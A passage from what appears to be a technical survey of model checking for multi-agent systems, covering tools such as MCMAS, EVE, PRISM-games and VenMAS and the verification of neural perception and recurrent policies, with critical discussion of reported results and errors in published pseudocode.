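Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2015) present MCMAS, an open-source checker that covers CTL, ATL and knowledge. According to *Logic Column 19* (2007), it builds one diagram for the transitions and one for the reachable states before it evaluates the formula. A standard example for knowledge is the dining cryptographers protocol, which lets a group find out whether one of them paid for dinner without revealing who. *Petri Net Based Symbolic Model Checking for Computation Tree Logic of Knowledge* (2020) reports tests in which MCMAS returned results within 5 hours for 32 and 36 cryptographers, but had none after 12 hours for 30 and 34. More agents can therefore take less time, perhaps because some of the diagrams happen to be more compact.

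EVE, the tool of Gutierrez and colleagues, performs rational verification, which considers only runs that a Nash equilibrium can produce. For each set of agents that might reach their goals, it looks for a run on which these agents succeed and the rest could stop any other agent from succeeding by deviating. It solves parity games to find where they could do this. In a model of servers that exchange updates, EVE found an equilibrium for eight agents and 256 states in 78 minutes. Checking a formula on the equilibrium runs took longer, and exceeded the two-hour limit with seven agents. Gutierrez and colleagues write that they chose such cases only to measure performance.

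In a three-player game with five states, EVE reported an equilibrium and two other tools, MCMAS and PRALINE, reported none. Strategies in EVE can depend on the other agents' past actions, but strategies in MCMAS and PRALINE depend only on states. If two different deviations lead to the same state, agents that see only states cannot tell whom to punish. The verdict can therefore depend on how the tool defines a strategy, even when every agent is hand-written.

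PRISM-games checks the probabilistic and reward formulas described earlier, as well as equilibria. For turn-based games, the 2022 symbolic version uses diagrams that can end in any number, not just 0 or 1. Its largest test, a robot navigating among people, had 17 million states. The symbolic version built a diagram of about 118,000 nodes in 5 seconds and checked the property in under 3 minutes, while the explicit version ran out of memory. But on a task-scheduling game with 9.6 million states, the explicit version took 32 minutes and the symbolic version took 111 minutes. Expected completion times can differ from state to state, which leaves fewer identical parts of the diagram to merge.

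Concurrent games take more work to check because the checker solves a one-step game in every state. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) extends PRISM-games to concurrent games whose probabilities the modeller knows only within a range, such as a 5 to 10 per cent chance of losing a message. The checker treats nature as an extra opponent that picks the worst values within the ranges, so a guarantee holds for all values in them. The largest games tested had over 2 million states, or about 400,000 when the checker had to find equilibria.

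More expressive logics further reduce the size of the models a checker can handle. *Hyper Strategy Logic* (2024) extends HyMASMC to formulas that compare several runs, such as one stating that an agent can reach its goal without revealing a secret to an observer. The tool handled eight of nine example models, but the ninth, with about 15,000 states, was too large. The formulas came from templates, and the paper does not claim that they are all realistic requirements.

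### Learned proposals for strategies

Most of these tools search for strategies systematically. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose strategies and a checker to test them. Each strategy is a list of rules, and the agent follows the first rule whose condition is true. In the corridor, A's list could be "always go" and B's "if *a*, go; otherwise wait". The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩≤k ψ means that C can guarantee ψ with lists whose conditions have a total length of at most *k*. The number of possible lists grows exponentially with *k*, so trying them all soon becomes impractical.

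The language model, Qwen3-32B, receives the game, the coalition, the limit *k* and the goal, and writes a list for each member. The checker VITAMIN rejects lists that are too long or that use unavailable actions. Otherwise, it removes the transitions that the lists rule out and checks the goal on what remains. For the two corridor lists, this leaves only the run Start, A-over, Done. If a proposal fails but an ordinary ATL check shows that C has some strategy, possibly one that exceeds *k*, the language model gets a description of the failure and another try.

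Aruta and colleagues built a dataset of 4,211 problems and report results for 1,411 of them. The outcome was correct in 92 per cent of these, including problems where the language model proposed no strategy and the ATL check confirmed that none exists. In 41 cases the checker rejected the final proposal. In another 72 the language model proposed no strategy although the ATL check found that one exists, but some of these may not be mistakes, because there may be no strategy within the limit. The figures leave out 51 problems where the language model's output was cut off. If all of these belonged to the test set and counted as failures, the accuracy would be about 89 per cent.

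NatSTV, an earlier tool that searches exhaustively, took under a second for 6 states but 5 minutes for 12, and timed out at 14. The new method took about 70 seconds for 6 states and 200 seconds for 50 states with a coalition of 11 agents and a limit of 100. The comparison favours the new method, because a higher limit gives an exhaustive search more lists to try but makes it easier for a proposal to qualify. But an exhaustive search that finishes can prove that no list within the limit works, whereas the new method can rule out a strategy only when the ATL check is negative. The new method also works only on small games, because the whole game has to fit into the language model's input.

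The checker tests the rule lists themselves, so the language model's mistakes cannot make a certified strategy wrong. Once certified, the lists can run without the language model. The proof would not cover an agent that got each action from the language model.

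## Experiments with neural perception in the model

The agents tested in the previous section had no network to simplify. Other researchers keep a trained network unchanged in the model and simplify everything around it. In their models, the network only reads the environment, and programmed rules choose the action. A proof then covers the network's mistakes, at least for the inputs that the model allows. However, the checks get much slower with every step the system takes.

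### Neural interpreted systems

The neural interpreted system of Akintunde and colleagues extends the interpreted systems described earlier. Each agent's local state has two parts, a private state (such as its speed) and a percept, which stores what its network last reported. The agent's rules can use nothing else. The environment has its own state, which is a list of real numbers. Each step has three stages:

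1. Every agent picks an action that its protocol allows in its local state.
2. The joint action changes the private states and the environment.
3. Each agent's network reads the new environment state, together with the agent's own local state, and outputs a new percept.

For robot B in the corridor, the environment state could be the distance *d* to robot A, and the percept could be whether the network's output f(*d*) exceeds 1. The protocol would allow "go" only when this is true. If B used a camera instead of receiving *d* directly, the model would also need a formula that maps each distance to an image.

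The rest of the model has to be piecewise linear, like the network. Akintunde and colleagues note that a network of ReLU units can approximate a curved function as closely as the modeller likes, but the proof then applies to the approximation. The initial states form a box, such as all distances between 8 and 10 metres, and a check covers every state in it.

### Encoding one ReLU unit

As described earlier, the verifier turns the search for a violation into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). The function max(0, z) is not linear, so the verifier uses the big-M method, which needs a lower bound *l* and an upper bound *u* on z. In the version that Akintunde and colleagues give in their paper on non-deterministic environments, four constraints and a variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, define the unit's output *y*:

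*y* ≥ 0,  *y* ≥ z,  *y* ≤ *u*δ,  *y* ≤ z − *l*(1 − δ).

The first unit of B's network has z = *d* − 2. If *d* lies between 0 and 10 metres, z lies between −2 and 8, and the constraints become

*y* ≥ 0,  *y* ≥ *d* − 2,  *y* ≤ 8δ,  *y* ≤ *d* − 2δ.

With δ = 1, the second and fourth constraints force *y* = *d* − 2, and the first then requires *d* to be at least 2. With δ = 0, the first and third force *y* = 0, and the second requires *d* to be at most 2. At a distance of 4 metres, for example, the only solution is δ = 1 and *y* = 2, and the unit's output is also 2.

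The second unit has z = *d* − 5, which lies between −5 and 5. We call the two outputs *y*₁ and *y*₂. To check that B never goes when A is within 3 metres, we add the constraints *d* ≤ 3 and *y*₁ − *y*₂ > 1 and run the solver. It finds no solution, because *y*₁ is at most 1 and *y*₂ is at least 0. This proves the property for infinitely many distances at once. With a limit of 4 metres instead, the solver could return *d* = 3.5, where the network outputs 1.5 and B goes.

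The number of constraints grows only in proportion to the number of units, but a solver may have to try many combinations of the on/off variables. Tight bounds on the units' inputs reduce the number of combinations. For example, when *d* is at most 3, the second unit's input never rises above −2, so the unit is always off and its variable can be fixed at 0. Verifiers find such bounds by passing ranges of values through the network layer by layer.

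### Encoding a choice and every reply

For each joint action, one set of constraints links a state of the whole system to the next state. This set includes the networks of all the agents.

Suppose that two aircraft, the ownship and the intruder, each have two possible accelerations. The formula ⟨⟨*own*⟩⟩ X *safe* means that the ownship has an acceleration that leads to safety whichever one the intruder picks. The verifier looks for a violation, which is a starting state where

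- if the ownship picks its first acceleration, some reply leads to an unsafe state, and
- if the ownship picks its second acceleration, some reply leads to an unsafe state.

Both conditions have to hold for the same starting state, so the program contains constraints for both. To express "some reply", it uses two on/off variables for each condition. They must add up to 1, and the one that equals 1 determines which transition's constraints apply. A single step therefore needs four copies of the transition.

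For two steps, the program has to repeat all this from each of the two resulting states, which adds eight more copies. The number of resulting states doubles again with each further step. Most of the growth comes from this branching, because the ownship may choose differently in each new state.

Akintunde and colleagues tried a second encoding, which replaces the choice between replies with a separate program for each combination of replies. A solution to any of these programs is a violation. Computers can therefore solve them in parallel and stop at the first solution, but the number of programs grows very quickly. The encoding rules give the following sizes when each pilot has two choices. The intruder formula, ¬⟨⟨*int*⟩⟩ Xᵏ ¬*safe*, means that the intruder cannot ensure that the aircraft are unsafe after *k* steps.

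| Steps | Transitions in the single program | Separate programs, ownship formula | Separate programs, intruder formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 64 | 8 |
| 3 | 28 | 16,384 | 128 |
| 4 | 60 | 1.1 billion | 32,768 |
| 5 | 124 | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 2.1 billion |

### The two-aircraft test

Akintunde and colleagues tested their tool, VenMAS, on two aircraft that both use VerticalCAS, a prototype system for avoiding collisions. Every second, VerticalCAS gives the pilot one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". If the aircraft's climb rate already complies, the pilot keeps it. Otherwise the pilot picks one of two accelerations. For "do not descend", Kwiatkowska and colleagues list these as 7.33 and 9.33 feet per second squared.

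Each aircraft has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. A network takes four inputs: the altitude difference, the two climb rates and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. It has seven hidden layers of 45 ReLU units, 315 in total, and outputs a score for each advisory. The advisory with the highest score is chosen. If each transition used only one network per aircraft, the single program for five steps would have 124 × 630 = 78,120 on/off variables for the units alone, before any bounds fixed some of them.

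The ownship starts by descending at 5 feet per second and the intruder by climbing at the same rate, with 25 seconds until they lose horizontal separation. Both pilots' last advisory is "clear of conflict". The intruder's initial altitude relative to the ownship is within 2 feet of −30, 10, 50 or 90 feet. At −30 feet the intruder is below the ownship and the two are converging, while in the other cases they are moving apart. *Safe* means the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart vertically. The table gives the time in seconds that the single program took to decide the ownship formula on a desktop computer, with a limit of one hour.

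| Steps | −30 feet | 10 feet | 50 feet | 90 feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 4.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 303 | 994 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 4 | Timed out | Timed out | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| 5 | Timed out | Timed out | 9.63 | 9.22 |

The intruder formula gave the same pattern, so the single program settled 32 of the 40 cases. With separate programs, VenMAS settled every case up to two steps and none at four or five. At three steps, it settled the intruder formula from all four altitudes but the ownship formula only from −30 feet, probably because the ownship formula needs 128 times as many programs. From −30 feet, the separate programs could be much faster than the single program when they finished. At three steps, they settled the intruder formula in 22 seconds when run one after another, while the single program took 907 seconds.

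Akintunde and colleagues believe that the single program does better when there is no violation, because ruling out one program with tight bounds is quicker than ruling out many, and that separate programs do better when the solver soon finds a violation. The starting values in the paper don't fully fit this explanation. From 50 feet, the aircraft can get at most 93 feet apart in two steps under the permitted accelerations, even if both pilots cooperate. That is still unsafe, so a violation exists, yet the single program was far faster there too. Either the tests used different values or something else made these cases easy.

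### What the aircraft verdicts leave out

The longest check ends five seconds after the start, when 20 seconds remain before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. An "unsafe" verdict therefore means that they may be at similar altitudes at that moment, not that they may collide. The formulas also describe only the last step, so the aircraft could be unsafe after four seconds and safe after five. A user can add a condition for each step but cannot remove the time limit, because the problem then becomes undecidable.

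Strategies in this logic don't have to be uniform. The ownship's pilot knows only the ownship's climb rate and the latest advisory, but the program lets the choice of acceleration depend on the exact altitude difference and the intruder's climb rate. If the ownship formula is true, the strategy that makes it true may therefore use information the pilot doesn't have.

Allowing only two accelerations is a further simplification, since VerticalCAS was designed to let the pilot use any acceleration within a range. With more options, an intruder might defeat a strategy that works in the model, or the ownship might escape from a situation that is unsafe in the model.

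The verdicts also depend on rounding. VenMAS stores real numbers in double precision, which gives about 16 significant digits. Its solver, Gurobi, accepts a solution that violates a constraint by up to one millionth. In the corridor check, a solver with this tolerance could report a violation at *d* = 3.0000005, although we required *d* ≤ 3. We could recognise such a false alarm by running the network on the reported input.

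Loose bounds can make these errors larger. Suppose the solver treats δ = 0.000001 as 0. A unit with an upper bound of 8 could then output 0.000008 when it should be off, which rarely matters. With an upper bound of a million, it could output 1. Later layers may amplify the error.

A rounding error in the other direction would be worse, because the solver might report no violation when one exists, and the user would have no counterexample to inspect. Akintunde and colleagues prove that their translation is sound and complete, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic. The network on the aircraft also rounds its calculations, and not necessarily in the same way as the solver.

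### Any number of identical agents

VenMAS can only verify systems with a known number of agents. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) removes this requirement for agents that are copies of one template. Each copy can observe which actions the agents took in the last step, but not which agents took each action or how many did.

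Because numbers don't matter to the agents, a single "zero-one agent" can stand for any number of them. Its state is the set of local states that at least one of these agents is in. If 400 agents have a health of 4 and 600 have a health of 1, the zero-one agent records only that both values occur. When agents in the same local state choose different actions, it records every resulting local state.

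To check a property of *m* agents, such as "agents 1 and 2 are both alive", the method builds an abstract system from *m* ordinary agents, the zero-one agent and the environment. Kouvaros and colleagues prove three facts about it:

- The abstract system simulates every real system with more than *m* agents.
- For any number of steps, some real system is large enough to simulate the abstract system for that long. It needs enough agents to fill every local state that the zero-one agent records.
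- A larger real system simulates every smaller one.

Therefore, if a property that must hold on every path is true in both the abstract system and the real system with exactly *m* agents, it is true for every number of agents from *m* upwards. For a property that must hold on some path, the method finds the smallest real system that simulates the abstract one for the required number of steps, then checks every size up to that one.

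The same results identify emergence thresholds. An emergence threshold is a number of agents such that a property holds in every system with at least that many agents, even if it fails in smaller ones.

Kouvaros and colleagues ran their test on a game in which a colony of agents needs a guard. Every agent starts with 3 health points, out of a maximum of 4, and dies when it has none left. An agent loses 2 points by guarding and regains 1 by resting while another agent guards. If nobody guards, every agent loses 3 points. They trained a network with two hidden layers of four units by having four copies play together. The network determines whether an agent volunteers, and a volunteer may then guard or rest.

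The first property was that agents 1 and 2 can both be alive after *k* steps. For two steps, this was true with two or more agents. For three, four and five steps, it was false with two agents and true with three or more.

With two agents, one guards and the other rests, which leaves them with 1 and 4 points. They then swap roles, and both have 2. At the third step, an agent that guards would drop to zero, and if neither guards, both would.

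Checking three agents for five steps took 133 seconds. Kouvaros and colleagues also checked larger colonies to show what happens without their method. With six agents, the check took 18 seconds for three steps and exceeded the one-hour limit for four.

The second property required two or three given agents to stay alive on every path. It failed after a single step because the rules let all the volunteers choose to rest, so the result reveals little about the network. The checks on the abstract system took up to 37 minutes, and some timed out at three and six steps.

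This test also did not require a method for neural networks. The network's only input is the agent's health, which has five possible values, so a five-entry table could replace the network exactly. An ordinary model checker could then check a colony of fixed size with no limit on the number of time steps. For example, if agents with 3 or 4 points volunteer, three agents can survive forever by taking turns. After the second step they have 2, 2 and 4 points, and they return to these values every three steps. Reducing any number of agents to a few is an advance, but the test does not show that the reduction works with a network too complex to tabulate.

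### Games on regions of a continuous space

Unlike these models, the games in *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) include probabilities. Each agent has finitely many private states, which can change at random, and a network that classifies the continuous environment into finitely many percepts.

A classifier divides the environment into regions where every point gives the same percept. For a ReLU network, the regions have flat sides, so a computer can store each one as a list of linear inequalities. Robot B's network produces two regions, one for distances up to 3 metres and one for distances above 3 metres.

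Points in the same region may still have different futures. If A approaches by 1 metre per step, it enters the nearer region from 3.5 metres but not from 6. The algorithm therefore splits the farther region at 4 metres, so that all points in each part move to the same region. It splits at 5 metres in the next round and at 6 in the round after that. This form of refinement splits regions according to where their points move, rather than in response to a spurious counterexample.

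The algorithm computes the best expected score that one agent can guarantee against the other. Rewards count less the later they come, so with a discount factor of 0.6, a reward of 1,000 counts as 216 if it comes three steps later. The algorithm starts with a value of zero everywhere. In each round it refines the regions, picks one point in each, and solves a one-step game there using the values from the previous round. One point is enough because the value is the same throughout the region.

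This works only if the rewards are constant within regions and a finite number of splits is always enough to make all points in each part move to the same region. Yan and colleagues prove that the values then converge to the true value of the game.

In their example, two cars move in a 4 × 4 square that contains two parking spots. The first car tries to park, and the second tries to crash into it. A classifier assigns each position to one of 16 grid cells. The algorithm converged after 46 rounds, which took 3,825 seconds. By then it had divided the positions of the two cars into 64 × 64 = 4,096 regions for each parking spot that the first car might be aiming for.

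Yan and colleagues trained a neural network with a single hidden layer of 10 units and computed its regions, but the timed run used a simpler classifier whose boundaries are the straight grid lines. A network's boundaries are less regular and could produce more regions, so the running time does not show how much computation neural perception would need.

The example also defines a crash by what the cars perceive. The first car loses 1,000 points if the classifier puts both cars in the same cell before the first car reaches its spot. Two cars may be in the same cell without touching, or collide across a cell boundary without losing any points. If a network misclassified a position, the score would be based on the wrong cell. Although the network is part of the model, a strategy with a high guaranteed score is therefore safe only to the extent that the classifier is right.

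The discount also affects behaviour. In one part of the square, where the first car cannot avoid a crash, it moves in a direction that looks pointless but delays the crash. A later crash loses fewer points, so the delay raises the score.

Yan and colleagues assume full information. The percept determines which actions a car may take, but the car's strategy can depend on the exact coordinates of both cars, which the classifier discards. A real car with only the percept might be unable to follow that strategy.

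In their follow-up paper, *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023), Yan, Santos and colleagues remove part of this assumption. One agent sees only its network's output, while its opponent sees everything. The partly informed agent chooses its actions according to a belief, a probability distribution over the states it may be in. The researchers applied the method to a car that meets a pedestrian and to a pursuit game. The method does not cover games in which both agents have a limited view.

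### Equilibria from one starting state

Pilots usually want to avoid each other, so treating the intruder as an enemy may be too pessimistic. In *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022) give each agent its own goal and look for equilibria over a fixed number of steps.

They also handle the network differently. The program starts from one exact state, tries every joint action, and runs the network on each state it reaches. This produces a finite tree of possible futures, and the search for an equilibrium uses only that tree. Because the program runs the network instead of encoding it as constraints, it works with any kind of network and needs no on/off variables. However, its result holds for a single starting state, whereas VenMAS covers every altitude in a band 4 feet wide.

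A game can have many equilibria, and Yan and colleagues look for the one with the highest total score. The usual method works backwards from the last step and picks the best equilibrium at each point. They prove that the resulting total can be arbitrarily far below the best possible, because the equilibrium that is best late in the game may give the agents a reason to make earlier choices that lower the total. Their alternative starts from any equilibrium, keeps most of the game tree fixed and improves the choices along one path at a time. The total never falls, but it may not reach the optimum.

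They tested the method on the two aircraft, adding each pilot's level of trust in the advisories. Trust tends to rise when the pilot complies and fall otherwise. When both pilots aimed to increase the altitude difference, they reached a safe distance in fewer steps than in the earlier analysis with a hostile intruder.

In a second version, the score also rewarded trust and low fuel use, and the required distance was 200 feet. The table shows the results when changes in both pilots' trust were partly random.

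| Seconds until horizontal separation is lost | States | Time to build the tree | Altitude difference reached | Advisories ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 251 | 0.1 s | 82 feet | None |
| 3 | 3,174 | 4.4 s | 123 feet | None |
| 4 | 36,639 | 1,497 s | 199 feet | 20% |

With four seconds left, the pilots save fuel by ignoring some advisories and end up 1 foot short of the required distance. This result depends on how the modeller chooses to weigh fuel against safety in the score. Running the network outside the optimisation removes one source of difficulty, but the number of states still grows about twelvefold with each second.

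### Approximating the network to check larger ones

Exact encodings limit the size of the network as well as the number of steps. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) instead relaxes the network, replacing it with an over-approximation that is easier to compute. It checks whether small changes to the input can change the result in systems where a network's outputs feed a program that reasons with probabilities. It doesn't check properties over time or what coalitions can achieve.

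Relaxing the corridor network can make the proof of a true property fail. A common relaxation drops the on/off variable and allows any output between the ReLU graph and a straight line above it. For the first unit, with *d* between 0 and 10, the line is 0.8*d*. At 3 metres, the relaxed unit may output anything from 1 to 2.4, so the relaxed network's output may exceed 1 and the proof that B waits fails. If we compute the bounds only for distances up to 3 metres, the line becomes *d*/3, which is at most 1, and the proof succeeds.

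A verifier can therefore divide the inputs into smaller ranges and relax the network separately on each. Hosseini and colleagues combine bounds of this kind with MILP and adaptive splitting. They report checking bounded properties about ten times as fast as the previous best methods, for agents whose networks choose the actions and may have memory.

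## Experiments with neural policies that have memory

In the systems above, a network reads the environment and programmed rules choose the action. Many trained agents instead use a single network, called a policy, to turn observations directly into actions. If the observations show where things are but not how fast they move, the policy needs memory. For example, robot B needs two successive distance measurements to tell whether robot A is approaching.

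Hosseini and colleagues verify systems of such agents, which they call memoryful neural multi-agent systems. Each step has three stages:

1. Every agent receives an observation, which may leave out part of the environment's state.
2. Its recurrent network combines the observation with its hidden state, and outputs an action and a new hidden state.
3. The environment moves to one of the states that the joint action allows.

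A joint state consists of the environment's state and every agent's hidden state. The formulas are in LTL, and their atomic propositions are linear inequalities about the environment, such as "the angle is at most 0.1". The policies are fixed after training, so only the initial joint state and the environment's responses, such as gusts of wind, can vary between runs.

### Bound propagation through time

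The least computationally demanding of the methods keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each variable. It starts with the ranges of the initial states, passes them through the networks and the environment to get ranges for the next step, and repeats this until it reaches the step that the formula mentions. The ranges over-approximate the reachable states, so the method can prove a formula but not refute it, and it returns "unknown" if the proof fails.

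The paper illustrates this with a small recurrent network. It has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which can take any values between 0 and 1 at every step, and a hidden state *z*, which is also its output and starts at 0:

*y*₁ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

*y*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

new *z* = max(0, *y*₁ − *y*₂ + *z*)

Here *y*₁ lies between 0 and 1 and *y*₂ between 0 and 2, so the method computes bounds of −2 and 1 for *y*₁ − *y*₂. It therefore raises the upper bound on *z* by 1 at every step.

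| Step | Range computed for *z* | True value of *z* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 to 3 | 0 |

In fact *z* always stays at 0, because *y*₁ − *y*₂ is never positive. It equals −2*x*₁ if *x*₂ is at least *x*₁, and −(*x*₁ + *x*₂) otherwise. The computed range is too wide because the method combines *y*₁ = 1 with *y*₂ = 0, which cannot occur together. If *y*₁ is 1, then *x*₁ is 0 and *x*₂ is 1, so *y*₂ is also 1. The hidden state carries this error into the next step, where the method adds it again. As a result, the method can prove "*z* is at most 2" for two steps but not for three.

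Tighter bounds slow this growth but do not stop it. The straight-line relaxation from the previous section gives *y*₁ ≤ (*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 1)/2, so *y*₁ − *y*₂ is at most 1/2. The upper bound on *z* therefore rises by only half a unit per step, and the proof works for four steps but fails at the fifth.

The paper's pseudocode has an error in the final comparison. It tests an inequality only with all variables at their lowest values and with all at their highest. Suppose the inequality is *x*₁ − *x*₂ ≤ 0 and both variables lie between 0 and 1. The difference is 0 in both cases, so the pseudocode returns "true", although the difference can be as large as 1. A correct test would combine the highest *x*₁ with the lowest *x*₂. The error does not affect limits on a single variable, such as an angle, and most of the experiments use such limits.

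### Recursive MILP and adaptive splitting

Recursive MILP describes the reachable states exactly. To describe the states after *t* steps, it takes the constraints for *t* − 1 steps and adds variables for the new joint state and constraints that link it to the previous one. The recursion ends at the initial states. Each ReLU unit gets an on/off variable, as in the previous section. The solver then maximizes the formula's left-hand side and compares the result with the limit.

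In the example, *y*₁ and *y*₂ now depend on the same variables *x*₁ and *x*₂, so the solver cannot combine *y*₁ = 1 with *y*₂ = 0. It finds that the largest possible *z* after three steps is 0.

The program contains one copy of the system's transition for each step, so four steps need four copies. VenMAS, the tool from the two-aircraft test, needed 60 because its pilots could choose between accelerations. The solver may still have to try many combinations of on/off variables. The small network has three units, so three steps give nine variables and up to 512 combinations.

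Adaptive splitting reduces this number by using the ranges from bound propagation to find units that are always on or always off. These units need no on/off variable. In the example, *x*₁ + *x*₂ is never negative, so the unit for *y*₂ is always on. This leaves six variables and at most 64 combinations.

The tool tries bound propagation first. If this gives no verdict, it reuses the ranges for adaptive splitting and runs recursive MILP.

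### Properties without a time limit

No algorithm can settle every unbounded property of these systems, as we saw earlier, but three methods can settle some of them. The table uses the release operator R, where ψ R φ ("ψ releases φ") means that φ stays true up to and including the step where ψ first becomes true, or forever if ψ never does.

| Method | Can prove | Can refute |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a fixed number of steps | F, U, R | G, U, R |
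| Lasso search | Nothing | F, U, R |
| Inductive invariants | G, R | F, U |

Even for the operators listed, each method may end with "unknown".

A lasso refutes F φ by returning to an earlier state without reaching φ. When agents have memory, the environment and every hidden state must match exactly. If an agent's memory counts the steps, no joint state recurs, so lasso search cannot refute anything. The search also requires the exact constraints of recursive MILP, since a loop found in an over-approximation may be spurious.

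The pseudocode for this search is also wrong. For each number of steps, it collects the states that the system can reach without satisfying φ, and it reports a violation if two of these sets overlap. But the sets can overlap even when no run loops. Suppose a robot starts either 1 or 2 metres from its goal and moves 1 metre closer per step. After one step, a robot that started at 2 metres is at 1 metre, which is also a possible starting point, so the first two sets overlap. The pseudocode would report that the robot may never arrive, although it always arrives within two steps. Hosseini and colleagues correctly define a lasso in the text as a single run that visits the same state twice, and a tool that follows this definition avoids the mistake.

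To prove G φ, the tool looks for an inductive invariant, as in the safety proofs described earlier. Here the invariant is a set of joint states in which φ is true, and the tool searches for it in two directions:

- **From the initial states outwards.** It adds the states reachable after one step, two steps and so on, until a step adds nothing new. The result is the smallest invariant.
- **From all conceivable joint states inwards.** It computes which states are still possible after one step, two steps and so on, until φ is true in all of them. It also has to check that φ holds during those first steps.

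For the small recurrent network, the outward search ends after one step, because *z* starts at 0 and is still 0 after that step. This proves that *z* is at most 2 at every step, although bound propagation could not prove it for three steps. In some other systems, the search never ends. If a robot halves its distance to a wall at every step, each step adds a new position, even though the robot never hits the wall.

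### Balancing a pole and swinging a pendulum

The experiments use standard environments for training agents. The environments' equations of motion contain sines and cosines, which linear constraints cannot express, so Hosseini and colleagues replaced them with piecewise-linear approximations. Approximating the sine over a full circle with 16 straight pieces of equal width, for example, gives an error of up to about 0.02. More pieces reduce the error but require more on/off variables.

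The framework could account for this error by letting the environment move to any state within a margin of the approximate one. If the margin were wide enough, the model would be an over-approximation, and a proof would also hold for the original equations. The paper doesn't describe such a margin, so its verdicts apply to the approximated environments. The difference matters most for properties without a time limit, because a small error at each step can accumulate.

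In the first environment, a pole stands on a cart, and the policy pushes the cart left or right. The policy observes the cart's position and the pole's angle but not their speeds. The formula requires the pole's angle to stay within a limit and the cart to stay within 1 unit of the centre. The tool searched for invariants up to a depth of nine steps, with a time limit of 10,000 seconds.

| Policy | 4.5° | 6° | 9° | 18° |
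|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 16 units | Refuted, 2.7 s | Refuted, 2.3 s | Refuted, 2.0 s | Refuted, 2.3 s |
| One layer of 32 units | Proved, 41 s | Timed out | No invariant, 7,571 s | Timed out |
| Two layers of 16 units | Proved, 9.8 s | Proved, 5.3 s | Proved, 9.3 s | Proved, 11.7 s |

The policy with two layers of 16 units was much easier to verify than the one with a single layer of 32, although both have 32 units in total. For the single-layer policy, the proof at 4.5 degrees also covers the other three cases, because a pole that never tilts more than 4.5 degrees never tilts more than 18. The tool did not use this and checked each limit separately.

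These are proofs about all future steps, which VenMAS could not provide, but several details make it unclear what they establish:

- The printed formula limits the angle in one direction only, so a pole that falls the other way satisfies it. In the lunar lander test below, the formula limits the angle in both directions.
- The paper says that the pole starts vertical, "i.e." at an angle of 90 degrees, but it also says that the angle ranges from −24 to 24 degrees.
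- The 16-unit policy breaks the 18-degree limit after a single step. From an upright start at the centre, this would take a very high initial speed or a very long time step.
- Three of the four proofs for the two-layer policy used the inward search and ended at depth 1. The search starts from all states, including carts 4.8 units from the centre, and an ordinary cart could not get from there to within 1 unit in one step.

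Some of these may be misprints, and the tool may have used a smaller set of states than the paper gives. Until someone resolves these discrepancies, the results show that the method can finish on networks of this size, but they are weak evidence that the policy would balance a real pole.

In the second environment, the policy swings a pendulum upwards by applying a torque. It observes the position of the free end, whose height is 1 when the pendulum is upright. The formula F (*height* ≥ *h*) requires the free end to reach height *h* at some point. The table shows how long each check took and the step at which it ended, with a maximum of 20 steps.

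| Policy | *h* = 0.85 | *h* = 0.90 | *h* = 0.95 | *h* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 10 units | 60 s, step 15 | 32 s, step 13 | 86 s, step 19 | 183 s, step 20 |
| One layer of 20 units | 2,156 s, step 19 | 6,903 s, step 20 | 5,314 s, step 20 | 6,012 s, step 20 |
| Two layers of 10 units | 8,626 s, step 18 | Timed out | Timed out | Timed out |

Checks that ended before step 20 reached a definite verdict, but those that ended at step 20 may only have run out of steps. Bound propagation alone settled none of the cases. The checks took 33 to 216 times as long with 20 units in one layer instead of 10. Hosseini and colleagues write that the 10-unit policy performed worst of the three.

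The formula is also weaker than the task, because a pendulum that swings through the upright position once and falls back satisfies it. To require the pendulum to stay up, we would need FG (*height* ≥ *h*).

### Landing a spacecraft

The third test compares the method with two earlier methods. A policy with two recurrent layers of 32 units steers a lunar lander in uncertain wind. The policy can fire one of three engines or do nothing. The formula holds if the lander's angle is within a limit after exactly *t* steps.

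One earlier method, a 2019 tool called RNSVerify, unrolls the recurrent network into an ordinary one, which quickly becomes very large. The other, published in 2023, uses recursive MILP without bound propagation or adaptive splitting. The table gives the times for a limit of 18 degrees.

| Steps | RNSVerify | Recursive MILP alone | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 s | 6.1 s | 0.1 s |
| 3 | 440 s | 29 s | 14.5 s |
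| 5 | 8,295 s | 84 s | 56 s |
| 8 | Timed out | 340 s | 211 s |
| 10 | Timed out | 1,784 s | 453 s |

In Hosseini and colleagues' figures, the new method was between 1.3 and 4 times as fast as recursive MILP alone from four steps to ten, across all three angle limits they tried. This is less than the gain of around an order of magnitude that they describe for larger numbers of steps. The gain was much larger for one and two steps, where bound propagation settled every case in about a tenth of a second. The new method was about 150 times as fast as RNSVerify at five steps.

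The comparison is narrow, since the formula describes the lander's angle at only one moment. It doesn't require the lander to land, or to have stayed within the limit before that moment.

### Teams of two and four agents

In the multi-agent test, two or four agents move on a plane that has as many landmarks as agents. They must cover all the landmarks without colliding. Each agent observes the positions of all agents and landmarks and either moves in one of four directions or stays put. Its policy has two recurrent layers of eight units. The agents may start anywhere in a square with sides of length 2.

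Let *p* mean that agent 1 is at a landmark, or very close to one. The two formulas are

G≤t F≤t *p* (agent 1 keeps returning to a landmark), and

F≤t G≤t *p* (agent 1 reaches a landmark and stays for *t* steps).

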